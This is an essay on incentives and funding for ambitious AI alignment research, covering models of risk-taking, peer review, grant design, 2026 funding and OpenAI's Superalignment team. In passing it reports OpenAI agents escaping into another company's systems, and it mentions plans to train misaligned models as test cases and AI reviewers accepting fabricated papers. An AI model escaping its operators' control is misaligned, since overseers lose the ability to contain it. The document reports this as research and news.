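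Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows work on an experimental project that fits the company's research priorities and aim to produce something public, such as a paper. In one earlier cohort, more than 80% of fellows produced papers. That rate suggests that most of the projects were not long shots, which makes sense for people who need to demonstrate their ability.

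A MATS fellowship with an extension lasts about 9 to 15 months, which is enough time for the three-month test in the previous section and some follow-up work. A fellow with an ambitious idea could use that time to find out whether the idea is worth a three-year project.

### When each researcher can afford the bet

A student can reasonably attempt a long shot if she can test it early enough to still have time to complete a dissertation on something else. It helps if she has already finished a smaller project, because future employers can judge her on that. She should also ask her supervisor beforehand what would count as good work if the idea fails.

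An independent researcher needs savings or a secure grant that will last until the first informative result and, if that result is bad, through a job search. She also needs at least one respected person who follows the work closely enough to recommend her. Savings or a grant may not last long enough for some problems. In the comments on *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, one participant expected many researchers to say that their approach had natural next steps but "could take a really long time". Someone whose money will run out in a year should look for a part of such a problem that she can finish before then.

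A company employee can risk a long shot if her manager has agreed to give it a fixed period and won't count its failure against her. If she has to leave to pursue it, a few years of high pay can provide the savings she needs.

A tenured professor can nearly always withstand a failed long shot, provided she keeps her post. Daniel Murfet took a larger risk when he gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. A professor who stays should make sure that no student's degree depends entirely on the long shot. She can do the riskiest work herself and give each student a separate question that is worth answering even if the main idea is wrong.

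## How publication and credit discourage risky projects

Savings or a permanent job can support a researcher whose long shot fails, but neither earns her credit for attempting it. Other scientists judge her mainly by what she publishes, and a failed project often leaves nothing to publish. Many scientists and funders want bolder research, so why don't they reward people for trying?

### Why a failed attempt earns so little credit

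An ambitious project that fails looks much like idleness to outsiders. Someone who works hard on the long shot in the worked example has a 99% chance of producing nothing, compared with 100% for someone who does no work. If a field rewarded failed attempts and idleness equally, it would give nobody a reason to work.

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) analyses this problem with a "hidden action" model, which economists use when one party pays for work it can't observe. Here, scientists as a group reward individual researchers with jobs, grants and prestige. A researcher's close colleagues may know how hard she works, but most of the people who determine her career see only her list of publications.

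Each researcher in the model chooses how much effort *e* to make and how much risk *r* to take, both between 0 and 1. In the main example, she gets a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and publishable results are worth *r* on average. The expected scientific value of her project is therefore

*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*).

In one model, a researcher chooses how much effort to make and how much risk to take. If she makes a full effort and takes no risk, she always gets a paper, but it has no scientific value. The expected value is highest, at 0.25, when she makes a full effort and takes a risk of 0.5. An effort of *e* reduces her utility by 0.1*e*², and a reward of *w* adds √*w*, so she prefers a guaranteed reward to a gamble with the same average. Total rewards can't exceed the value of the science that researchers produce.

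If everyone received the same reward, luck wouldn't affect anyone's income, but nobody would have a reason to work. If all publications earned the same reward and failures earned nothing, researchers would work, but they would choose risk-free projects because those are the most likely to produce a paper. Larger rewards for more valuable results can make risky projects worthwhile again, but they also make incomes depend more on luck. The table shows the example's solution under three arrangements.

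| | Everyone can see effort and risk | Both hidden, researchers set the rewards | Both hidden, a planner maximises discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Risk | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Reward for a failed project | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Reward for a result worth 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Average scientific value | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Researcher's utility, less the cost of effort | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

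When researchers set the rewards themselves, they produce about 19% less than they could. They still prefer this arrangement to the planner's, which would leave too many of them with little to show for their work. On this account, a cautious field may have chosen rewards that make sense for its members, even though the public gets less science.

The result depends most on the assumption that effort is hidden. If people could observe effort but not risk, they could pay every hard worker the same, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risky projects. The result also assumes that researchers dislike uncertain incomes and choose the reward system for their own benefit. Gross and Bergstrom prove the result only when effort affects the chance of publication but not the quality of published work. For the more realistic case, where effort also affects quality, they give a numerical example that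 is consistent with it.

In their model, researchers are also identical and attempt only one project each. Over a career of moderately risky projects, repeated failure would reveal idleness, since a hard worker whose projects each have a 50% chance of failing has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row. But even a hard worker will probably fail at ten long shots in a row, so people could learn almost nothing from her record about how hard she worked.

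Long shots also need much larger prizes. If the effort a project takes lowers a researcher's utility by 1 unit, success on the safe project has to be worth about 1.1 units more to her than failure, because 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 1. Success on the long shot has to be worth 100 units more than failure. A field that wants researchers to work hard on long shots would do better to find out how those researchers work than to rely on prizes. That may be easier in alignment than in larger fields, because an employer or funder can often ask someone who has followed the project.

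### Judging proposals and judging results

Researchers often have to convince reviewers twice, first to fund a project and later to publish it. Gross and Bergstrom argued in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) that these two kinds of review favour different projects.

In their example, 70% of scientists are sure that there is no life on Mars, and 30% are equally sure that there is. A definitive test would be worth 1 to each person whose mind it changed and nothing to anyone else. A researcher who believes in Martian life expects her study to change 70% of minds, so she values it at 0.7. Reviewers who consider only what they themselves would learn value the proposal at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If they consider what other scientists would learn, they value it at 0.42 on average.

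The effect is stronger for someone with an unpopular idea. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a new theory of goals is correct, while everyone else gives it a 5% chance. The value of a result is the square of how far it moves other people's beliefs, which is one of the measures Gross and Bergstrom use. If the test is conclusive, she expects a value of

0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.05² ≈ 0.81.

The reviewers use the same formula with their own odds and get 0.05. They would assign 0.25, five times as much, to a question on which they were evenly split. She therefore has reason to do the unpopular project if she can pay for it herself, but to propose a different one if she needs a grant.

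The reviewers may well be right. Researchers tend to overrate the projects they choose, and if the theory fails, her result will only confirm what everyone already thought. Judging finished work lets her act on a private belief, but she still bears most of the consequences if she is wrong.

Some journals now accept a study on the basis of its design, before anyone knows the results. These "Registered Reports" keep a null result from wasting the researchers' work, but they also give reviewers' prior doubts more influence. They suit planned experiments better than mathematical theories, because a theorist may not know what she will try to prove until halfway through.

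### When successful labs train the next generation

A field can also change without anyone responding to incentives, because successful researchers train more new researchers. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated this process with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to start out cautious or risk-taking.

In each round, a cautious lab has an 80% chance of earning 1 unit of credit. Risk-taking labs earn more when they succeed, but their chances are lower and vary from lab to lab, down to zero for some. The oldest lab in a random sample then closes, and the lab with the most credit in another sample produces a new one that inherits its attitude to risk.

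Risk-taking can spread even when it earns lower rewards on average. With a reward of 10 for each risky success, the average risk-taking lab earned about 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious lab, yet each type took over about equally often. Roughly a third of these risk-taking labs could never succeed, but the best could average 1.8 units a round. Only labs near the top reproduced, so the failures mattered little. Stronger competition helped risk-takers for the same reason, although it may make individual researchers more cautious.

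Risk-taking labs lose some of their advantage if students can't repeat their supervisor's success. A supervisor can teach students to extend a standard model, but not to have ideas like Einstein's. When O'Connor gave each new risk-taking lab a fresh random chance of success, students from a lab averaging 1.8 units could expect only about 0.5. With a reward of 7 for risky successes, cautious labs usually took over. Large enough rewards could still favour risk-taking, because a few new risk-taking labs succeeded in each generation.

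In alignment, a successful bet is therefore more likely to spread if it produces methods others can learn. Timaeus's researchers can teach students singular learning theory, for example, but someone who succeeds through one inspired guess has less to pass on. But O'Connor's simulations ran for 1,000 rounds, and a field that expects superintelligence within a few years may not have time for even one full academic generation. Short fellowships speed up the process but leave mentors less time to teach anything difficult.

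### Experiments on reviewers

These models assume that people choose projects partly to suit whoever judges them. Experiments give some idea of what judges of proposals like.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers read 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it. The team measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

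The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after the team adjusted for topic, authors' records and several other features. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores, which suggests that reviewers preferred moderate novelty.

That comparison used only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the team lacked details about authors from outside the university. The team also couldn't assign novelty at random, so the very novel proposals may have been worse. But reviewers disagreed about the very novel proposals no more than about others. If reviewers had seen them as long shots, some might have given very high scores for the possible payoff, so they may not have recognised that payoff at all.

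The evidence about expertise is firmer because the assignment was random. Reviewers scored proposals about a point lower when the subject was closest to their own work, probably because they noticed more flaws. This could distort comparisons between alignment agendas. If specialists judge a proposal in agent foundations and non-specialists judge one on testing models, the agent foundations proposal may score lower even if the two are equally good.

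In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked 605 experienced reviewers to score summaries of imaginary biomedical proposals. Each reviewer scored one version with no weaknesses and another with moderate risk in the method, the lead researcher, or both. The risky version got a worse score from 79% of reviewers when the method was risky, 65% when the researcher was, and 88% when both were.

Those percentages don't show that reviewers are too cautious, because the riskier version offered no extra benefit and anyone comparing expected values should have preferred the safer one. A more worrying result is that reviewers' ratings of a proposal's importance and originality influenced its overall score less when it was risky. Reviewers also gave the research environment a lower rating, although its description hadn't changed.

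Gallo and Schmaling suggest that reviewers gave more weight to the risks because the summaries described them more precisely. In one summary, the risk was that the later stages couldn't go ahead if a treatment proved toxic in the first, while the benefit was described only as high potential impact. Alignment proposals often have the same imbalance. A researcher can say exactly which theorem may be false, but may explain only vaguely how a proof would make AI safer. It would probably help to describe a specific failure that the proof would let developers prevent. Fewer than 8% of the invited reviewers completed the study, and they didn't discuss the proposals as a real panel would.

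*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias appeared mainly in the first round, when panels saw only a short description and a CV.

But scientists don't always prefer safe projects. *Choose Your Moments* asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects, and they tended to favour those on which reviewers disagreed. Specialists in the subject liked disagreement most. If funding agencies average reviewers' scores, they may therefore be more cautious than the scientists who advise them.

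### Where alignment researchers publish

Alignment researchers can post their work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum without going through a journal, but many also need conference papers for their careers. In 2026 the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, criticized the existing options. The table combines their criticisms with the new journal's rules.

| Venue | What tends to do well | What tends to lose out |
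|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | Measurable improvements to current models | Ideas that may matter only for later systems |
| Traditional journals | Finished contributions to an established discipline | Work whose importance depends on knowing the alignment literature |
| Online forums | Popular ideas that people can discuss at once | Technical work that needs slow, expert checking |
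| Alignment Journal | Theorems, impossibility results and precise arguments | Benchmarks, datasets and methods judged mainly by performance |

The founders have a journal to promote, and their criticisms are judgements rather than measurements. But some important work did struggle to get published. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* lists MIRI's paper on logical induction as hard to publish in traditional venues, along with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential argument that a trained model might pursue goals of its own. A lack of expert review can hurt a project, since a single review of logical induction later changed Open Philanthropy's mind about MIRI.

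Conferences make safe projects more attractive because their results are easier to judge. Someone who improves a lie detector for AI models can report its accuracy, and a reviewer can compare that figure with the previous best. Someone who spends a year working out what it means for a model to lie may have only a definition to submit, and the reviewer may not know why anyone needs it. A researcher who must publish every year to get her next job therefore has good reason to work on the detector, even if she thinks the definition matters more.

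Forums make bold ideas easier to publish, but researchers there can become well known for announcing an agenda, whereas in Gross and Bergstrom's model they earn rewards only for results. Forums therefore encourage people to propose long shots without giving them much reason to finish the work. Braun's main critic worried about this kind of enthusiasm on LessWrong.

Moving everything to conferences might make matters worse. *Publish or perish*, a forum post, urges alignment researchers to write for existing academic communities. One commenter argued that a lot of important technical work is hard to explain to people outside a subfield, and doubted that getting it into machine learning conferences was the answer. A reply complained that researchers write sub-par forum posts instead of aiming higher. Both could be right if alignment mostly lacks expert reviewers, whatever the venue.

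The Alignment Journal seeks papers whose claims would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. It also invites negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". A good explanation of a failure is evidence of effort, so crediting such explanations could weaken the conflict in Gross and Bergstrom's model, though it wouldn't help a researcher who can't tell why her project failed.

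Careful reviewing is also hidden work, and the Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers for it. Under one suggested scheme, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a public summary. The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its effect on careers will depend on whether employers value its papers, and earning that regard may take longer than setting up the journal.

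### Automated writing and reviewing

AI can now write and review complete papers cheaply. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model what could happen if researchers and reviewers adapt to each other. In their model, researchers either explore or write whatever is likely to be accepted, while reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. People and AI systems can use any of these strategies.

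The table shows a researcher's payoff in their illustrative example, where acceptance is worth 1. The first number is the chance of acceptance and the second is the cost of producing the paper.

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory paper | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Paper written to be accepted | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |

Researchers do better by exploring until more than 25% of reviews are superficial, after which they do better by writing safe papers aimed at acceptance. Those papers add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of researchers write them, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially. Researchers and reviewers then give each other a reason to continue. Depending on where it starts, the field can settle into either careful review with exploration or superficial review with safe papers.

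The decline in scientific value would not show up in the number of accepted papers, because 65% of submissions are accepted either way. If a paper written for acceptance has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. Faster writing can also cause the decline by itself. If researchers can write two papers for acceptance in the time one exploratory paper takes, writing for acceptance yields 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 even when every review is careful, compared with 0.45 from exploring.

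Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and the conclusion would reverse if the safe papers were more valuable than the exploratory ones. They cite evidence for parts of the mechanism. In one test, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that other AI systems had fabricated. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, but the AI model GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o is now old, and the human result differs from what Boudreau and colleagues found, so it isn't clear that replacing human reviewers would always hurt novel work.

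Alignment is especially vulnerable to this problem because AI systems already do much of its research, and papers about current models are among the easiest to automate. The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, and may give reviewers a specialised AI report on each paper, costing $30 to $50. The report could free an expert to consider whether the paper's question matters, or it could become the superficial review that Liu and colleagues fear.

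Automation could also make it easier to reward ambitious projects that fail. An AI agent can record every experiment it runs, including those left out of the paper. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, auditors looking for hidden flaws in automated research were right 54% of the time when they saw only the manuscript and 82% when they also saw records of the work. A researcher whose long shot failed could publish such records to show that she had tested the idea properly. But agents can easily run many experiments, so reviewers would need to judge how well she chose them rather than how many she ran.

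## How funding can tolerate failure

Even a well-documented failure helps a researcher only if someone will pay for her next project. If funders drop everyone whose first project fails, a sensible researcher will choose one that is unlikely to fail.

### Why it can pay to tolerate early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem over two periods. In each period, a researcher can use a standard method, try a new one, or do very little. The funder sees only whether she succeeds. The new method is less likely to work at first, but an early success would show that it is better than the standard one.

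Suppose the standard method works half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. Over two attempts, a researcher who tries the new method first, and goes back to the standard one if it fails, can expect 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes. Using the standard method both times would give 1.0, so the funder wants her to try the new method first. The table shows how likely various events are, assuming that someone who does little succeeds 20% of the time.

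| Event the funder could reward | Standard method | New method first | Little work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Success in both periods | 25% | 40% | 4% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 30% | 16% |
| Early failure | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Rewarding early success favours the standard method, so in Manso's solution the funder pays nothing for an early success alone and saves the reward for two successes, which favours trying a new method. The funder also pays for a success that follows a failure, because otherwise a researcher whose idea had failed would have no reason to keep working. If the new method is very risky, the best contract may pay for the early failure too, so that someone who fails twice can earn more than someone who succeeds once and then fails.

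The funder has to commit to both periods in advance. A series of one-period contracts is a more expensive way to encourage exploration and sometimes can't work at all, because rewarding early success favours the standard method and rewarding early failure favours idleness. The threat of dismissal deters idleness but also makes safe methods more attractive.

In a laboratory test by Ederer and Manso, people had to find the best location for a simulated lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose pay didn't penalise early failure ended up in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for performance throughout.

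Long shots are harder to reward than lemonade stands. In the model, all successes are equally valuable, and an idea with a 1% chance of being sound would succeed twice only 1% of the time, far less often than the standard method. Rewarding two successes would therefore no longer favour exploring.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested the theory on American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints researchers for about five years and lets them change projects. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. Their recent output clearly affected the decision only at the second review. Researchers who lost their appointments received two more years of money while they looked for other funding. An ordinary NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a specific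 project, usually for three to five years, and the money stops if the agency doesn't renew the grant.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed ordinary grants. The researchers dropped 49 people who had no good match, leaving 417. They then gave more weight to prize-winners who resembled the investigators in characteristics such as gender, type of laboratory, earlier funding and highly cited papers. Finally, they compared how each group's output changed.

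By this estimate, the appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. About half of that last increase came from publishing more papers. The chance that any one paper reached the top 1% rose by about 41%.

The investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, and roughly 35% to 43% more that did better. If the institute had merely picked rising stars, we would expect fewer flops, so this suggests that the investigators were taking more risks. Their papers also covered newer topics and overlapped less with their own earlier work.

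The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder that judged the programme at three years would have seen no benefit.

However, the appointments weren't random, and the team had no data on the runners-up. The selection committee may have recognised people who were about to branch out anyway. Investigators also received generous budgets and detailed advice from leading scientists, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than researchers with NIH grants. The study therefore tests money, freedom, feedback and patience together, and can't show how much patience contributed. According to a critique on the blog Nintil, the effect is perhaps too good to be true, and the model probably wouldn't work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the feedback could get worse if the programme grew, because it takes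 so much of elite scientists' time.

There is more evidence that ordinary grant funding disfavors risky research. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 NIH grant cycles and found that the agency renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. This was true for all four measures of risk, including departure from an investigator's earlier work, and the penalty was larger for new investigators.

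Some scientists take the risk anyway. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into that project and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. But he wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly without strong results in time, and his story doesn't include scientists who took similar risks and failed.

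### Whether longer or larger grants encourage risk

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate two parts of the Howard Hughes package. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million that lasted two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list of five that included pursuing riskier projects.

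Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking on average, but they increased it among professors with tenure. Doubling a grant's length raised the share of professors choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among those with tenure than among those without. Professors without tenure may face a decision about their job long before a ten-year grant would produce results.

In a survey about hypothetical grants, larger grants made professors more likely to say they would expand their current projects and less likely to say they would try new directions. There was only weak evidence that larger grants encouraged risk. Realistic changes to a grant shifted choices by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. Only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey.

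A European study that Ke and colleagues describe seems to find the opposite. European Research Council grants made early-career winners more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but had no such effect on advanced researchers. The two results may be compatible, because a first large grant can give a young scientist the freedom to take any risk at all, while a few extra years may matter only to someone whose job is already safe.

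An independent alignment researcher differs from both groups because her grant is often her salary. A five-year grant would give her the job security that tenure gives a professor, so it might affect her choices more than the survey suggests. It would do less for someone who expects to apply for a job at an AI company next year and needs a paper by then.

### What each kind of funding does after a failure

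| Instrument | After a failure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Long grant to a person | She keeps her funding and tries something else | The funder may support weak work for years |
| Programme manager | The manager changes or ends the project and can redirect the money | The results depend on one person's judgement |
| Staged grant | The money stops at the next checkpoint | Researchers prefer ideas that will pass early checks |
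| Prize | The researcher has paid for the attempt herself | Only people with other funding can compete |
| Lottery among good proposals | She can enter the next draw on equal terms if reviewers still approve her proposal | The funder ignores some useful information |

Staged grants are the cheapest way to fund many long shots. Suppose the long shot in the worked example costs $100,000 a year. Without an early test, each attempt costs $300,000, or $30 million per expected success. With the good three-month test described earlier, an attempt costs about $82,000 on average, or $8.2 million per expected success. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) also emphasises how effective staged grants are. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* goes further and argues that a string of grants with milestones can replace one long grant, since even a theorist can present intermediate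 results and failed approaches at a review.

If a researcher loses her income when an idea fails its test, she has good reason to propose ideas that will pass. The funder can avoid this by stopping the project but continuing to pay her while she tests another idea. Similarly, Howard Hughes investigators can drop a failing project without asking for new money.

Stopping and restarting payments can also make laboratories lose staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) quotes one laboratory head whose technician had already started another job by the time the laboratory's money arrived.

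A programme manager can make finer adjustments than a fixed checkpoint allows. At ARPA-E, the American energy agency, staff can shrink or end projects, and programme managers also choose what to fund. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites evidence that these managers favour proposals on which reviewers disagree, without significantly reducing short-term performance. This approach would be harder to copy in alignment if only a few dozen people can judge the most unusual proposals.

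Prizes do not tolerate failure, because they pay only winners. If an attempt costs $300,000 and has a 1% chance of success, the prize has to be $30 million for a competitor to break even on average. The sponsor must also be able to recognise a winner. A prize could therefore suit one of the Alignment Research Center's precise conjectures about random networks, since a computer could check the proof. It would not suit a vague problem such as finding out whether a model has good intentions.

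The case for lotteries is that reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. Wang describes an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, of which 620 won funding. Of the winners, 59% would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and only 9% of all applications would always have won. New Zealand's Health Research Council runs one scheme as a ballot among proposals that pass peer review. Looking safer doesn't improve a proposal's chances in the draw, but reviewers can still reject a long shot before it gets that far.

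Some funders try to rescue such proposals with a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected. Judged by later citations, choosing papers with one unusually strong supporter did about as well as a lottery, while choosing those with the highest average scores did better by 7.75 percentile points. This counts against golden tickets as a way to raise average citations, but the papers were already finished, and a funder of long shots cares more about a few extreme successes than about the average percentile.

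### Money for ambitious alignment work in 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit pursuing a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution says $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It plans to pass on a small part of the money to other alignment projects and shared infrastructure.

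Like Manso's contract, these terms don't require researchers to produce an early success, because the conditional money depends on the organisation's growth and needs. The terms don't guarantee patience within the organisation, though, where research directors will still decide whose idea to continue.

The $40 million that a Coefficient Giving grantmaker mentioned in reply to Braun was Max Nadeau's rough count of a year's grants. He counted only grants to researchers who knew the LessWrong literature well and were using mathematics to seek stronger assurance that AI is safe. Nadeau said this was more than his organisation had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024, but he didn't claim it was enough. The Resolution grant, which came about two months later, was four times as large.

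Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also invites founders to start new organisations for ambitious AI safety work on important problems that "no one owns". In Britain, the AI Security Institute's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds independent research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the project.

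Much larger sums may follow Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Giving 1% of the founders' pledge to alignment would pay for seven grants the size of Resolution's. But global health and animal charities also hope for a share, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

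### Timid funders or too few good proposals

The Resolution grant is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders generally avoid ambitious work. Coefficient Giving confirmed it only six weeks after the first conversation. But Resolution's founders were already well known, so the grant is weak evidence of how a funder would treat an unknown researcher with a strange idea.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding in that area. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" proposals it found.

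That is evidence of a shortage of good proposals, though it is hard for a long shot to be ready to start. A researcher with a new theory of goals may not know what she will do in her second year. Applicants also write the proposals they expect to get funded, as the Dutch grant holders did when they kept risky elements out of the core of their projects. A funder with a cautious reputation could therefore receive few ambitious proposals and conclude that few people have ambitious ideas.

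Project Tailwind may help settle the question because it openly invites ambitious proposals. If many strong founders apply for the first time, part of the problem was that nobody had invited them. If the project attracts money and attention but few credible plans, the problem is more likely a shortage of people.

The shortage of grantmakers could itself push money towards large organisations. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people direct all AI safety grants, which will soon exceed $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year. A grantmaker who spent that on long shots costing $300,000 each would have to approve one or two every week, and also assess the proposals they rejected. Making one large grant to an organisation that can choose its own projects is much easier.

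Hazell notes that grantmakers also create opportunities themselves, for example by recruiting founders, which takes even more of their time. Funders could get more help judging proposals. One participant in the discussion of Braun's post said that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders send them.

### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first. Resolution can move people out of a research area that fails, but if Coefficient Giving lost confidence in the organisation, all six areas could lose their funding at once. The founders hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they have shown that partly automated research works. Having several funders would make the organisation more secure, but the need to show that the approach works first gives the founders a reason to want visible results early.

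A field that depends on a single funder can also repeat that funder's mistakes. Suppose a funder recognises a good but unusual proposal 20% of the time. If five such funders judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts the proposal is 67%. If all five ask the same advisers, the chance may be little better than 20%. New donors will therefore help unusual projects most if they hire different people or let researchers outside the usual circle choose some of the grants.

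Many of those donors will have made their money from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. For example, Redwood Research, which helped investigate the escape of OpenAI's agents into another company's systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

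One advantage of this dependence is that donors will have more to give if AI companies do well, which may also be when AI is advancing fastest and safety research is most urgent. But share prices could halve for reasons unrelated to the danger from AI, such as high borrowing costs. A five-year promise to a researcher is worth much less if the funder plans to pay for it by selling shares over those five years. A funder that wants people to rely on its patience can sell enough shares to cover the whole grant when it makes the promise.

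## How AI companies shape the ambition of their safety research

AI companies create donors and also employ many alignment researchers directly. Braun and his main critic disagreed about funding, but they agreed that these jobs pull people towards whatever problems are pressing. OpenAI once set up a team to resist that pull, and the team's history is the most detailed public evidence of what can go wrong.

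### OpenAI's four-year plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent AI or stop it from going rogue. It announced a team to solve the core technical problems within four years, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. OpenAI said that during those four years it would devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

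A team at OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would have to train the system on tasks that people can't easily judge, then search its behaviour and internals for problems. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious, but it considered alignment a machine learning problem that researchers could largely study on existing models. Even if the team couldn't become very confident in a solution, its findings were meant to help other people prepare.

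The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. People will one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, so the team had a small model teach a large one and measured how much of the large model's ability came through:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the small model (the teacher) scores 60%, the large model trained on its answers (the student) scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers (the ceiling) scores 90%. The student has then closed half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The team found that GPT-4 closed about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. This share rose to nearly 80% when the training encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. It was much lower when the models had to predict which chatbot replies people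 would prefer, a task closer to real alignment training.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The team had lasted ten months. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

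### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for more chips between reviews. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

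Sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned several possible readings. The table shows each reading as a percentage of a year's use of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

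| Reading | First year | Second and third years | Fourth year | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% each | 20% | 17% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% each | 5% | 4% |
| Mostly in the last year | 2% | 2% each | 14% | Under 2% |

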